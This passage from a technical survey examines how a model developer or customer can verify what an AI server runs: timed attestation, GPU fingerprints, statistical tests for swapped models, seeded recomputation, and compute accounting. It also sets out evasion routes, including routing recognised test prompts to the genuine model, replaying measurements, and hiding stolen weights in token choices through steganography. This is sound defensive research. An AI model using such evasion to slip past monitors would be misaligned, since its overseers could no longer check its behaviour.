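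In the example for the second protocol, a device has 100 KB of memory and at least 6 KB of malware. If the malware stays, the device can answer each challenge with a probability of about 94%. The chance of passing all 112 rounds is 0.94^112, or about 0.1%. This bound assumes that the attacker doesn't guess when computing hashes or answers.

Bursuc and colleagues designed these protocols for small, cheap devices, and a model server would be much harder to test. The developer would have to fill its CPU memory, GPU memory and disks at the same time, because otherwise it could move the weights from one to another. An accomplice machine could also be in the same rack. A signal in optical fibre covers two metres and back in about 20 nanoseconds, so the time limit would exclude a machine in another city much more easily than one on the next shelf.

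A bigger problem is that if the encrypted file is still in cloud storage, an operator needs to retain only the 32-byte key, not 140 GB. The 6 KB in the example has room for 192 such keys. Finding a single retained key would take far more rounds, for the same reason that sampling rarely finds a single changed block. Proofs of erasure are more useful for clearing malware from a machine before loading the weights than for showing that the operator can no longer use them.

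### Timing a GPU's checksum of its own code

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) uses a timed challenge to establish what code is running on an NVIDIA A100, a GPU from the generation before the H100. The method needs no signing key in the GPU. The verifier is a small program on the same computer, running in an Intel SGX enclave, a type of TEE. It is close enough to the GPU to measure delays precisely, since communication between the CPU and GPU takes about 500 nanoseconds.

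The verifier loads a program onto the GPU and sends it a set of random challenges. The program computes a checksum of its own code, reading it in an unpredictable order that depends on the challenges. If an attacker has changed the code, the checksum comes out wrong. The attacker could keep an original copy and redirect each read to it, but that takes extra instructions.

The researchers designed the program to make extra instructions noticeable. It occupies all the GPU's processing units and as many of their registers (the fastest storage on the chip) as it can. Malicious code that needs more registers has to use shared memory, where access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of four. The program also uses the current checksum to rewrite one of its own instructions on each pass.

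If the correct answer arrives in time, the verifier and the GPU agree on a secret key. From then on, the GPU accepts only commands that carry proof of that key, and the verifier can send it encrypted code and data. The developer could use this to deliver weights to an older GPU without hardware attestation. Ivanov and colleagues built a working prototype on the A100 and consider the approach practical.

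The method assumes that nobody can write a faster version of the checksum program. An attacker who found one could use the time saved to hide changes. The verifier also has to know the exact GPU model and clock speed, because a faster GPU would give the attacker the same advantage. Ivanov and colleagues trust the hardware and its firmware, and assume there are no physical attacks on SGX. Their attacker is a remote intruder with full control of the software, on a machine whose hardware the user or a trusted provider manages. A developer who distrusts the operator can't assume that a trusted party manages the hardware.

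### Identifying a rented GPU from its delays

Alpay and Alpay's topology certificates address the narrower question of whether a customer has received the GPU he is paying for. The customer needs only permission to run ordinary programs on it. A test program measures how long each of the GPU's multiprocessors (groups of processing cores) takes to read from different regions of memory. These delays depend on the chip's internal layout. The certificate contains a summary of the measurements, along with hashes of the test program, its settings and the raw data.

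The researchers rented five NVIDIA GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They ran the RTX 5090 under full load for six hours and measured it about once a minute. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, so the pattern is stable enough to serve as a fingerprint.

Alpay and Alpay tested whether fingerprints distinguish GPUs by comparing the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000. A classifier assigned all 358 multiprocessors to the correct chip using only the pattern of delays. But these are different products, and counting their multiprocessors (170 and 188) would also tell them apart. The test doesn't show that the method can distinguish two RTX 5090s, which the developer would need to recognise one particular machine. The paper relies on earlier research for that.

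They also used the delays to identify types of GPU. The V100's multiprocessors all had similar access to memory. The H200's multiprocessors formed two groups of 66, and reads from one group's side to the other took 31 extra cycles. The B200's formed two groups of 74, with 30 extra cycles. Because the extra delays are almost the same, distinguishing the H200 from the B200 depends largely on the group sizes. The study tested only one GPU of each type, so it can't show how much these patterns vary between chips of the same type.

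The certificate can also include evidence of location. Signals in fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds means the machine is at most 79 km away. Using 168 measurement points around the world, after discarding one with an impossible reading, the researchers placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They placed the V100, which had fewer measurement points nearby, within 270 km. The host can delay its replies to appear farther away than it is, but it can't make a signal arrive faster.

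The host could, however, forward the location challenges to a machine in an approved country. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this because the other machine's GPU would have different delays. Their argument holds only if the host can't falsify the measurements. Their certificate formula includes no nonce from the verifier, so a dishonest host might record the approved GPU's delays and replay them later. The method offers some protection against a seller who substitutes cheaper hardware, but not against an operator willing to forge the results. Alpay and Alpay also state that it doesn't establish whether the firmware is genuine, and it doesn't cover the weights.

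### Copies outside the tested machine

No challenge protocol can detect a copy of the weights kept outside the tested machine, because making the copy changes nothing in that machine. If the operator copies the decrypted weights to a portable drive, unplugs it and then runs the server as agreed, the server gives the same answers to every challenge, at the same speed, as it would if no copy existed. This is true whether the developer is testing that the weights are present, that the store has encrypted them or that the server has erased them.

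A failed challenge gives the developer a good reason to withhold the next key. A successful one shows that the data were present, encrypted or gone in the place tested, but a copy could still exist elsewhere. To prevent copying, the developer has to control what software can read the weights, and where it can send them, before releasing the first key.

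## Testing the answers to find out which model is being served

An operator could use the full model in GPU memory to answer every challenge and still serve customers from the 35 GB copy, so a verifier can test the replies customers receive instead. This requires an ordinary account, but no special hardware or cooperation from the operator.

One reply is weak evidence of which model is being served, because a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The same model can answer a prompt differently each time, and its reply may match another model's. Over many replies, models differ in how often they choose particular words, so the verifier can compare these frequencies with those of a copy he trusts. The developer in the running example can generate trusted replies from its own weights, while a customer of a closed model has to buy them from the company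 that made it.

These tests don't check how the server computed any particular reply. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with recomputation, in which a verifier uses the weights and the random seed to work out what the reply should have been.

### Comparing two samples of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the endpoint, then calculate a distance between the two sets of replies. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

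MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two trusted replies, y and y′ are two replies from the endpoint, k measures how similar two replies are, and E means the average. For k, Gao and colleagues count the positions where both replies have the same token. If both sources run the same model, replies are as similar across the two samples as within each one, and the distance is zero apart from random variation.

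Suppose the prompt asks for a colour in one word. The trusted copy answers "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two trusted replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two endpoint replies match with probability 0.5, as do a trusted reply and an endpoint reply. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

Any two samples differ somewhat by chance, so the verifier needs a threshold. In a permutation test, a program pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. The random splitting removes any real difference between the sources, so the new distances show what chance alone produces. If 12 of the 1,000 are at least as large as the original distance, the p-value is 1.2%. The verifier would flag this endpoint if they accept a 5% risk of flagging an honest one, but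 not if they accept only a 1% risk.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had quantized or watermarked. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Many endpoints return text without showing where each token ends, so an outside verifier often has to compare characters, which is harder. The test still detected every swap between different model families, but it detected swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. An operator who wants to save money is likely to choose a swap within a family, which is harder to detect.

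### What audits of commercial endpoints found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. An endpoint passed if its answers matched those of either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, and 11 (35%) matched neither. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Together's endpoints all passed; Liang, a co-author, discloses in the paper that he co-founded the company.

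A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ. The replies from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. This may mean that Perplexity served a different model, but its replies also varied less than the original's, which a different sampling setting could cause with the same weights.

Later audits used different methods on different endpoints, so their results don't form a trend. Nearly all the endpoints in *Forty Questions* matched their names, but that is an easier test to pass than matching a whole distribution of replies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to other companies' models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its replies had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini, and its replies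 matched a Qwen2.5 model. A normal price is therefore not evidence enough that the model is genuine.

### Why Cai and colleagues turned to hardware

No operator in these audits knew the test and tried to pass it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how such an operator could evade the available methods.

Several of these tests failed when the model had only been quantized. Text classifiers trained on 10,000 replies from each version of a model could not distinguish the original from an 8-bit copy. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. Exam scores were no more useful. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%.

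Comparing replies word for word would wrongly reject honest providers. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely token, which should remove the randomness. Over 100 prompts, the replies from commercial services still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

An operator can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or split requests between the genuine model and a substitute. When 20% of replies came from an 8-bit copy, the MMD test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag an honest one. On smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from it. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results against quantization, so a verifier should measure the test's detection rate on the model in question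 before relying on a pass.

Some providers also return the probability that the model assigned to each token, which is stronger evidence than the text. But a provider can stop returning these probabilities, and they vary slightly with hardware and software.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably against a determined operator, and they recommend attested inference in TEEs. On an H100 handling 64 requests at once, a TEE reduced throughput by less than 3%. Their paper came out in April 2025, six months before researchers disclosed the TEE.fail attack. That attack weakens the case for relying on hardware alone, but output tests still have the same problems. The two kinds of evidence fail in different ways, since an attacker with a stolen signing key can forge an attestation report but can't use the key to make a smaller model write like a larger one.

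### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Models asked to choose at random tend to favour particular answers. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses these patterns to identify models cheaply. Bruckner tested 165 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The test had 10 questions in four languages, including requests for a number, a colour, an animal and a coin flip. Most models received each of the 40 versions 30 times, and the most expensive ones received each 15 times. Collecting the 326,047 replies cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

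Bruckner compares fingerprints by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Two halves of one model's answers typically differed by 0.140, and answers from different models by 0.463. The verifier has to set a threshold between these values. Lowering it rejects more genuine models, and raising it accepts more substitutes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common.

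| Questions used | Requests, at 15 per question | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Even the lowest error rate is too high to justify an accusation. Suppose four of 100 endpoints serve the wrong model. With 7.3% errors in each direction, the full test would flag nearly four of those, but also about seven that serve the right one. The test is better suited to choosing which endpoints to examine more closely. The error rate comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show how well the method detects a quantized copy of the same model.

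Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and 10 pairs exceeded his threshold for a suspicious difference. The threshold is the 5th percentile of distances between different models, so these 10 pairs differed more than the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this result when he writes that they differ more than two distinct models typically do. Some pairs did far exceed the threshold. Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail differed by 0.716, well above the typical distance between different models.

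In another case, one model seemed to have two names. Answers from Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, differed from those of an open Qwen3 model by only 0.141, about as much as two halves of one model's answers differ from each other. Bruckner presents these results as statistical findings, not accusations of fraud, since updated weights or permitted quantization can also cause differences.

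He argues that an operator would struggle to recognise the questions because a verifier can reword them endlessly, but he leaves testing this to future work. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of test questions of several kinds, including requests for random numbers, and misclassified 1% of ordinary requests. An operator could use such a classifier to send the test questions to the genuine model.

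### When only some requests go to another model

An operator can avoid detection more simply by swapping fewer requests. Suppose a program gives each reply a score, and the two models' average scores differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The number of replies needed to detect a change is:

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²

In this formula, d is the change in the average score, in standard deviations. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, z₁ is 1.645, and for 90% power, z₂ is 1.282. If the operator swaps the model on every request, d is 1 and n is 8.6, so nine replies are enough. If the operator swaps it on 5% of requests, d is 0.05, which is twenty times smaller, so the verifier needs 400 times as many replies, or about 3,430.

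This calculation assumes that the replies are independent, that both models' scores have the same variance, and that the verifier already knows the genuine model's average score. If he has to estimate that average from an equally large trusted sample, he needs about 6,850 replies from each source. Independence is the least safe assumption, because an operator who swaps models only at busy times might use the genuine model for all 3,430 requests that a verifier sends overnight.

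If the models differ more, the verifier can do better by counting unusual replies than by averaging all the scores. Suppose the two models' average scores differ by four standard deviations and the operator again swaps 5% of requests. By the same formula, averaging takes about 215 replies. With only 100 replies, about five come from the other model, and about four of those score more than three standard deviations above the genuine model's average. The genuine model scores that high about once in 740 replies. Flagging any endpoint with at least two such replies would catch the operator 93% of the time, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

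### API-TAIL and honest differences between providers

The main objection to all these tests is that honest providers run the same model in different ways. They use different software and temperatures (a setting for how random the replies are), put their own instructions (system prompts) before the user's text, and penalise repeated words. A verifier who compares all providers with one reference setup will mistake some of these differences for a swapped model.

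Mei and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by using a composite null hypothesis, which covers many honest configurations. The verifier flags an endpoint only if the replies contain more anomalies than any of those configurations would normally produce. The method has three steps:

1. The verifier runs the claimed model on his own hardware and scores how surprising each reply is to it. A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The program adds up how far each token's surprisal exceeds its expected value, then divides by the standard deviation for the whole reply.
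2. The program finds the one temperature at which the scores centre on zero. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the replies together, so this removes most of its effect.
3. The program counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold, the verifier has generated replies under 16 to 19 honest configurations and simulated many audits of each. For each configuration, he finds the count that only 5% of honest audits exceed, and he uses the highest of these.

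In the main tests, the threshold was five to eight unusual replies out of 200. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, at most 6.9% of simulated audits raised false alarms. To measure the test's statistical power, they mixed real replies from cheaper models with replies from their own copy of the claimed one. The table gives the probability of detection with 200 requests.

| Claimed model and length of replies | Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
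|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The requests for each audit cost less than 16 cents, and each audit also took two to eight minutes on a GPU. With the same composite threshold, 200 requests and short replies, Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the 10% swaps. Mei and colleagues adapted that test themselves for this comparison, so an independent replication would be useful. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also evaluates methods for estimating the share of requests that mixed endpoints swap.

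API-TAIL's accuracy depends on how complete its list of honest configurations is. When the researchers removed the penalties for repeated words from the list, the false-alarm rate for the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer rose to 26.9%. One provider openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid depending on wording by testing which software tools a model chooses for a task. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its tests, but this doesn't show how often it would flag an honest provider.

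The list also includes low-precision weights, so the method deliberately tolerates some quantization. With short replies, it flagged endpoints serving 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. The 35 GB copy in the running example has 4-bit weights, so the developer could not rely on this test to find it.

### One name for a changing configuration

The trusted reference can also go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. A verifier comparing that week's replies with an older sample could have detected the change and wrongly concluded that somebody had substituted another model.

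Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied how often the configuration behind a model name changes. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent OpenAI 69,600 requests, 11,600 to each of six model names, with the same prompt, seed, settings and account. They recorded the configuration codes, or fingerprints, that OpenAI returned with its replies.

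No model name had a stable code. The most stable, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. No code appeared in more than 18.8% of the replies for any model name. Customers treat dated versions as fixed, but a dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 codes.

The study shows that a customer can't use the name or the code to confirm that today's configuration is the one tested last month. A new code doesn't identify what changed, so the models themselves may not have changed all 37 or 223 times. For a closed model, the verifier should collect trusted replies at the same time as the replies under test, and ask the provider about a mismatch before treating it as fraud.

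### Conversations that begin with another model

Collecting the references on the same day isn't enough if the conversation itself changes the answers. Tian studied resellers that could start a conversation with the model a customer pays for, then switch to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

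The cheaper substitute tends to continue in the style of the text it receives. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a text classifier detected 72% of its replies, down from 97%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. To test whether style was the cause, Tian had a third model rewrite the earlier turns in its own style. The substitute's replies then moved toward that third model's style.

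These tests can also reject genuine models. When asked for a random digit in a new conversation, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of cases, but after a long conversation it answered 7 in 77%. A test based on random numbers, calibrated on new conversations, flagged the genuine Gemma in every long conversation and the genuine Sonnet in 28%. The MMD test had the same problem with all nine models that Tian tried, rejecting each in at least 55% of trials.

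In Tian's solution, LINEUP, the verifier sends the conversation history to the official model four times at each turn, then ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones by how closely each resembles the claimed model's writing. A reply that really comes from the claimed model is equally likely to take any of the five places. Such replies come last one time in five, so a single turn proves little, but the probability that they come last four turns in a row is only 0.16%.

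In tests on Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP detected 81% of the substitutions after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. An audit of Sonnet took 16 official requests and cost about 45 cents. The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet conversations. A reseller that knows the scoring method can generate several replies and send the one that looks most genuine. In tests on open models, choosing from eight replies reduced detection from 90% to 78%.

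### What replies can reveal about the mode

Replies provide evidence about only some of the facts that make up the example server's mode.

| Fact | What the replies can show |
|---|---|
| Weights | Often reveal a full swap, especially to another model family |
| Precision | Sometimes reveal a coarser copy, but a pass is weak evidence |
| Safeguards | Show whether the server refuses the requests tested |
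| Use | May reveal that someone has retrained the model |
| Encryption | Nothing |
| TEE setting | Nothing |
| Network | Nothing that shows the connection is closed |

Gao and colleagues could detect retraining more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. But their test detects a change that has already happened, so it doesn't show whether the machine is training a model now.

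The developer can test the safeguards by sending requests that the filters should block. If the server refuses all of 60 such requests chosen at random, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% get through. But the model may have refused on its own while the separate filter was off, or the operator may have recognised the test.

Encryption, debug mode and network access don't affect the calculation that produces a reply, so the server in the running example could pass every test of its answers while an administrator copied all 140 GB.

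## Recomputing the work and observing the hardware from outside

The developer in the running example has its own copy of the weights, so it can take a reply the server sent to a customer and work out whether the full model would have produced it. It doesn't have to judge replies by their style or word frequencies. The operator can't pass this check by recognising test questions, because the developer picks replies at random from ordinary traffic after they have gone out.

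The developer needs a record of the request, the reply and the sampling settings. It feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model together, and in a single pass the model scores every possible next token at every position, given the text that the server actually sent. The developer doesn't generate a second reply for comparison, because it could diverge from the first. If the server wrote "the bus was late" and the developer's copy chose "full" instead of "late", the two texts would continue differently and the rest of the comparison would be meaningless. According to *DiFR*, models often process finished text three to five times as fast as they generate it, so the check takes less time than the original work.

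### Predicting a random choice

A server chooses tokens using random numbers, which a program computes from a starting number called a seed. The same seed and program produce the same numbers, so a verifier who knows the seed can predict nearly every token the server chooses.

vLLM and many other programs choose tokens with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives each possible token a score, or logit. The program divides each logit by the temperature, adds noise computed from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total:

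token = the *i* with the largest ℓᵢ / T + gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the token's noise, which equals −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the chance of choosing each token equals the probability the model gives it.

Even with the same seed, the server and the verifier may get slightly different logits. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order depends on the type of GPU, the software and how many requests the GPU is handling at once.

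| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise | Verifier's total | Server's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.085 |
| green | 1.50 | 0.58 | 2.08 | 2.095 |
| grey | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.805 |

The totals differ by at most 0.015, but that is enough for the server to choose "green" where the verifier expected "blue", because the two were almost tied. The verifier therefore records a margin for each token, which is his highest total minus his total for the token the server sent. The margin is 0 for "blue", 0.02 for "green" and 1.30 for "grey". Rounding can't explain a margin of 1.30, so if the server sent "grey", it may have used another model or setting, or somebody may have chosen the word on purpose.

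Even an honest server can occasionally produce a wide margin, because servers usually discard unlikely tokens before choosing one, and a tiny rounding difference can move a token across the cutoff. In *DiFR*'s honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.12, and about one in 10,000 had a margin above 1.9. When the server used 4-bit weights, one token in 100 had a margin above 1.04. The verifier therefore caps extreme margins and averages over many tokens.

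### DiFR's token and activation tests

The researchers tested this method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 prompts. For the honest runs, they varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs sharing the model, and the serving software. They then introduced one fault at a time: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, the wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

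They report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty server looks more suspicious than an equally large batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
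|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The test needs this many tokens because a server with a minor fault often sends the expected token more than 95% of the time, and matching tokens provide no evidence. The small temperature change was hard to detect here because the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, which widened the range of acceptable margins. When the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough.

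API-TAIL would probably miss the 4-bit, 35 GB copy in the running example, but here 300 tokens (a little over 200 words) would probably expose it. The developer should first confirm this on its own model, since the largest model tested had fewer than half as many parameters.

Seeded recomputation also helps when the operator uses the smaller copy for only some requests. If he uses it for 5% of them, a random sample of 59 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one from the smaller copy. The verifier then has to recognise that reply without averaging it with the other 58, so this works best with replies of about 1,000 tokens.

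A simpler check measures how surprising the server's tokens are on average, without using the seed. The researchers got a faulty server past this check by adjusting its temperature until the average matched, but the seeded test still detected the fault.

The second version of DiFR compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its scores. The server uses a random projection known to both sides to compress the activations into a short fingerprint, which it sends with the reply. The verifier computes its own fingerprint the same way and measures the distance between the two. Activations contain far more detail than a choice of word, so two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997, and 16 tokens were enough to detect the 8-bit cache almost perfectly.

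However, the fingerprint doesn't show how the server chose its words. An operator can generate a reply with the cheap copy, run the finished text through the full model and send a genuine fingerprint. The researchers argue that the operator gains nothing, because they have to run the full model anyway. But by the researchers' figures, the operator could run it in the faster single pass and might keep part of the savings. The researchers recommend using both versions where the verifier needs high confidence, and the token version would catch this.

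Both versions require the weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use either version without the developer's help. The token version also requires the seed and the exact sampling procedure. vLLM already lets customers set a seed for each request, but some providers may use their own sampling procedures. The researchers didn't test speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

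At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the token with the highest logit, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, the researchers used this setting to check five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to those of the 16-bit model and Silicon Flow's to those of an 8-bit one, consistent with what each advertised. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, though an older chat template probably explains much of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra. A dishonest provider could use the right model only at temperature zero, so a developer needs the seeds to check ordinary traffic.

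### Limiting how fast weights can leak through replies

The same comparison can slow down theft of the weights. Suppose an intruder controls the model server, but the only data that can leave the building are replies to customers. He can hide the weights in the replies, a technique called steganography. Where two words fit equally well, he sends one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects the bits.

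*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data an intruder can send through the choice of tokens in a model's replies when a verifier reruns them. If the verifier would accept *n* different tokens at some position, the intruder can send at most log₂ *n* bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens left the intruder any choice. Without verification, the intruder could choose freely from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and send about 17 bits with each one.

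Their verifier also checks how likely each token was before the noise was added. A token that fails the seeded comparison counts as suspicious if it is among the model's eight most likely tokens, and as dangerous otherwise. A suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

The test used 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and covered two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen models, the larger being Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the intruder could send less than 0.5% of what he could send without the check, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long.

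A single server producing 2,000 tokens per second at 17 bits each would need more than a year to leak the example's 140 GB, even with no verification. A hundred servers together would need less than four days. The 200-fold slowdown would extend that to about two years, by which time the model might no longer be worth stealing.

The verifier needs to rerun only a small sample of the replies. Suppose a provider sends 1 TB of text a day as 500 million replies of 2 KB each, and 1% of them contain stolen data. A 0.02% sample would include about 1,000 of the replies with stolen data.

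False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation required. Rinberg and colleagues put the false-alarm rate below 1% in their abstract but at 0.01% in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, a provider that generates a billion tokens a day would get up to 10 million false alarms a day at the higher rate and 100,000 at the lower. The security team would have to look for patterns across users or machines instead of investigating each alarm.

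The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- Replies are the only way out, and each one answers a recorded request. The intruder can't use another network connection, a side channel or a portable drive.
- A log that he can't alter contains every request, reply and seed.
- He can't predict or influence which replies the verifier will rerun.
- The verification server is honest. It could be a separate machine with almost no network connection, or run in a TEE.

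The first assumption requires somebody to have already verified the network part of the server's mode. The intruder may write the requests as well as the replies, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that carefully chosen prompts might give him more choices. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, has since found that the bound is weaker under hostile inputs.

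### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Recomputation requires a checker who has the weights and whom everyone trusts. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement, because it lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing the private data it used. A model server would publish a commitment to its weights, which is a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each reply, it would send a proof that those weights produced the reply. The customer could check the proof without having the weights or trusting the hardware.

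The obstacle is the time needed to create a proof. *DiFR* cites a 2025 compiler by Chen and colleagues that took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. At that rate, a proof for a 300-token reply would take just over nine days. If this time grew in proportion to the model's size, each token from the 70-billion-parameter example would take more than seven hours.

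The developer already has the weights and can recompute the work with a tiny fraction of the computation a zero-knowledge proof requires, so it would gain little from a proof. A proof would be more useful to a customer of a closed model, who can't recompute anything, but today's proofs are too slow for ordinary use.

### Checking whether a cluster also trains models

Even if every reply came from the right model, the operator might also have used the same machines to train a new model, or to retrain the developer's model to remove its safeguards.

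In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a harder version of this problem, in which states check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work was what the operator claimed, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres. They propose six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

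For a cluster of 1,000 GPUs whose operator claims only to serve models, a check could work like this:

1. The operator declares every job, with its model, code, data, GPUs and running time.
2. The verifier reruns a random sample on a small cluster that both sides trust. For replies, this is seeded recomputation. For a declared training job, the verifier starts from one saved copy of the weights and checks that the declared data and code lead to the next.
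3. Network taps record the data that pass between GPUs, and software compares them with what the declared jobs should have sent.
4. Power sensors show whether the GPUs were as busy or idle as the operator claimed.
5. Inspectors count the GPUs and check that nobody has bypassed a tap or a sensor.

The verifier then adds up the hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. In a 30-day month, the cluster has 720,000 GPU-hours available. If verified jobs and confirmed idle time account for 700,000 of them, 20,000 are unexplained.

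Whether that is acceptable depends on what the verifier wants to rule out, because compute accounting can rule out a large training run much more easily than it can rule out retraining that removes the model's safeguards. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, so 20,000 unexplained GPU-hours a month would take 18 years to add up to one such run. But retraining the model on one billion tokens would take only about 290 GPU-hours, so the operator could do it dozens of times a month within those 20,000 hours.

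Limiting the network has the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Serving 30,000 tokens per second at four bytes each sends out only 0.12 MB per second. Training across groups would require exchanging gradients, the corrections to the weights. For the example model, one set of gradients at two bytes per weight is 140 GB, which would take 39 hours to send over a 1 MB per second link. New training methods that exchange less data would weaken this limit, and a single group of 128 GPUs could still do the smaller retraining job in under three hours.

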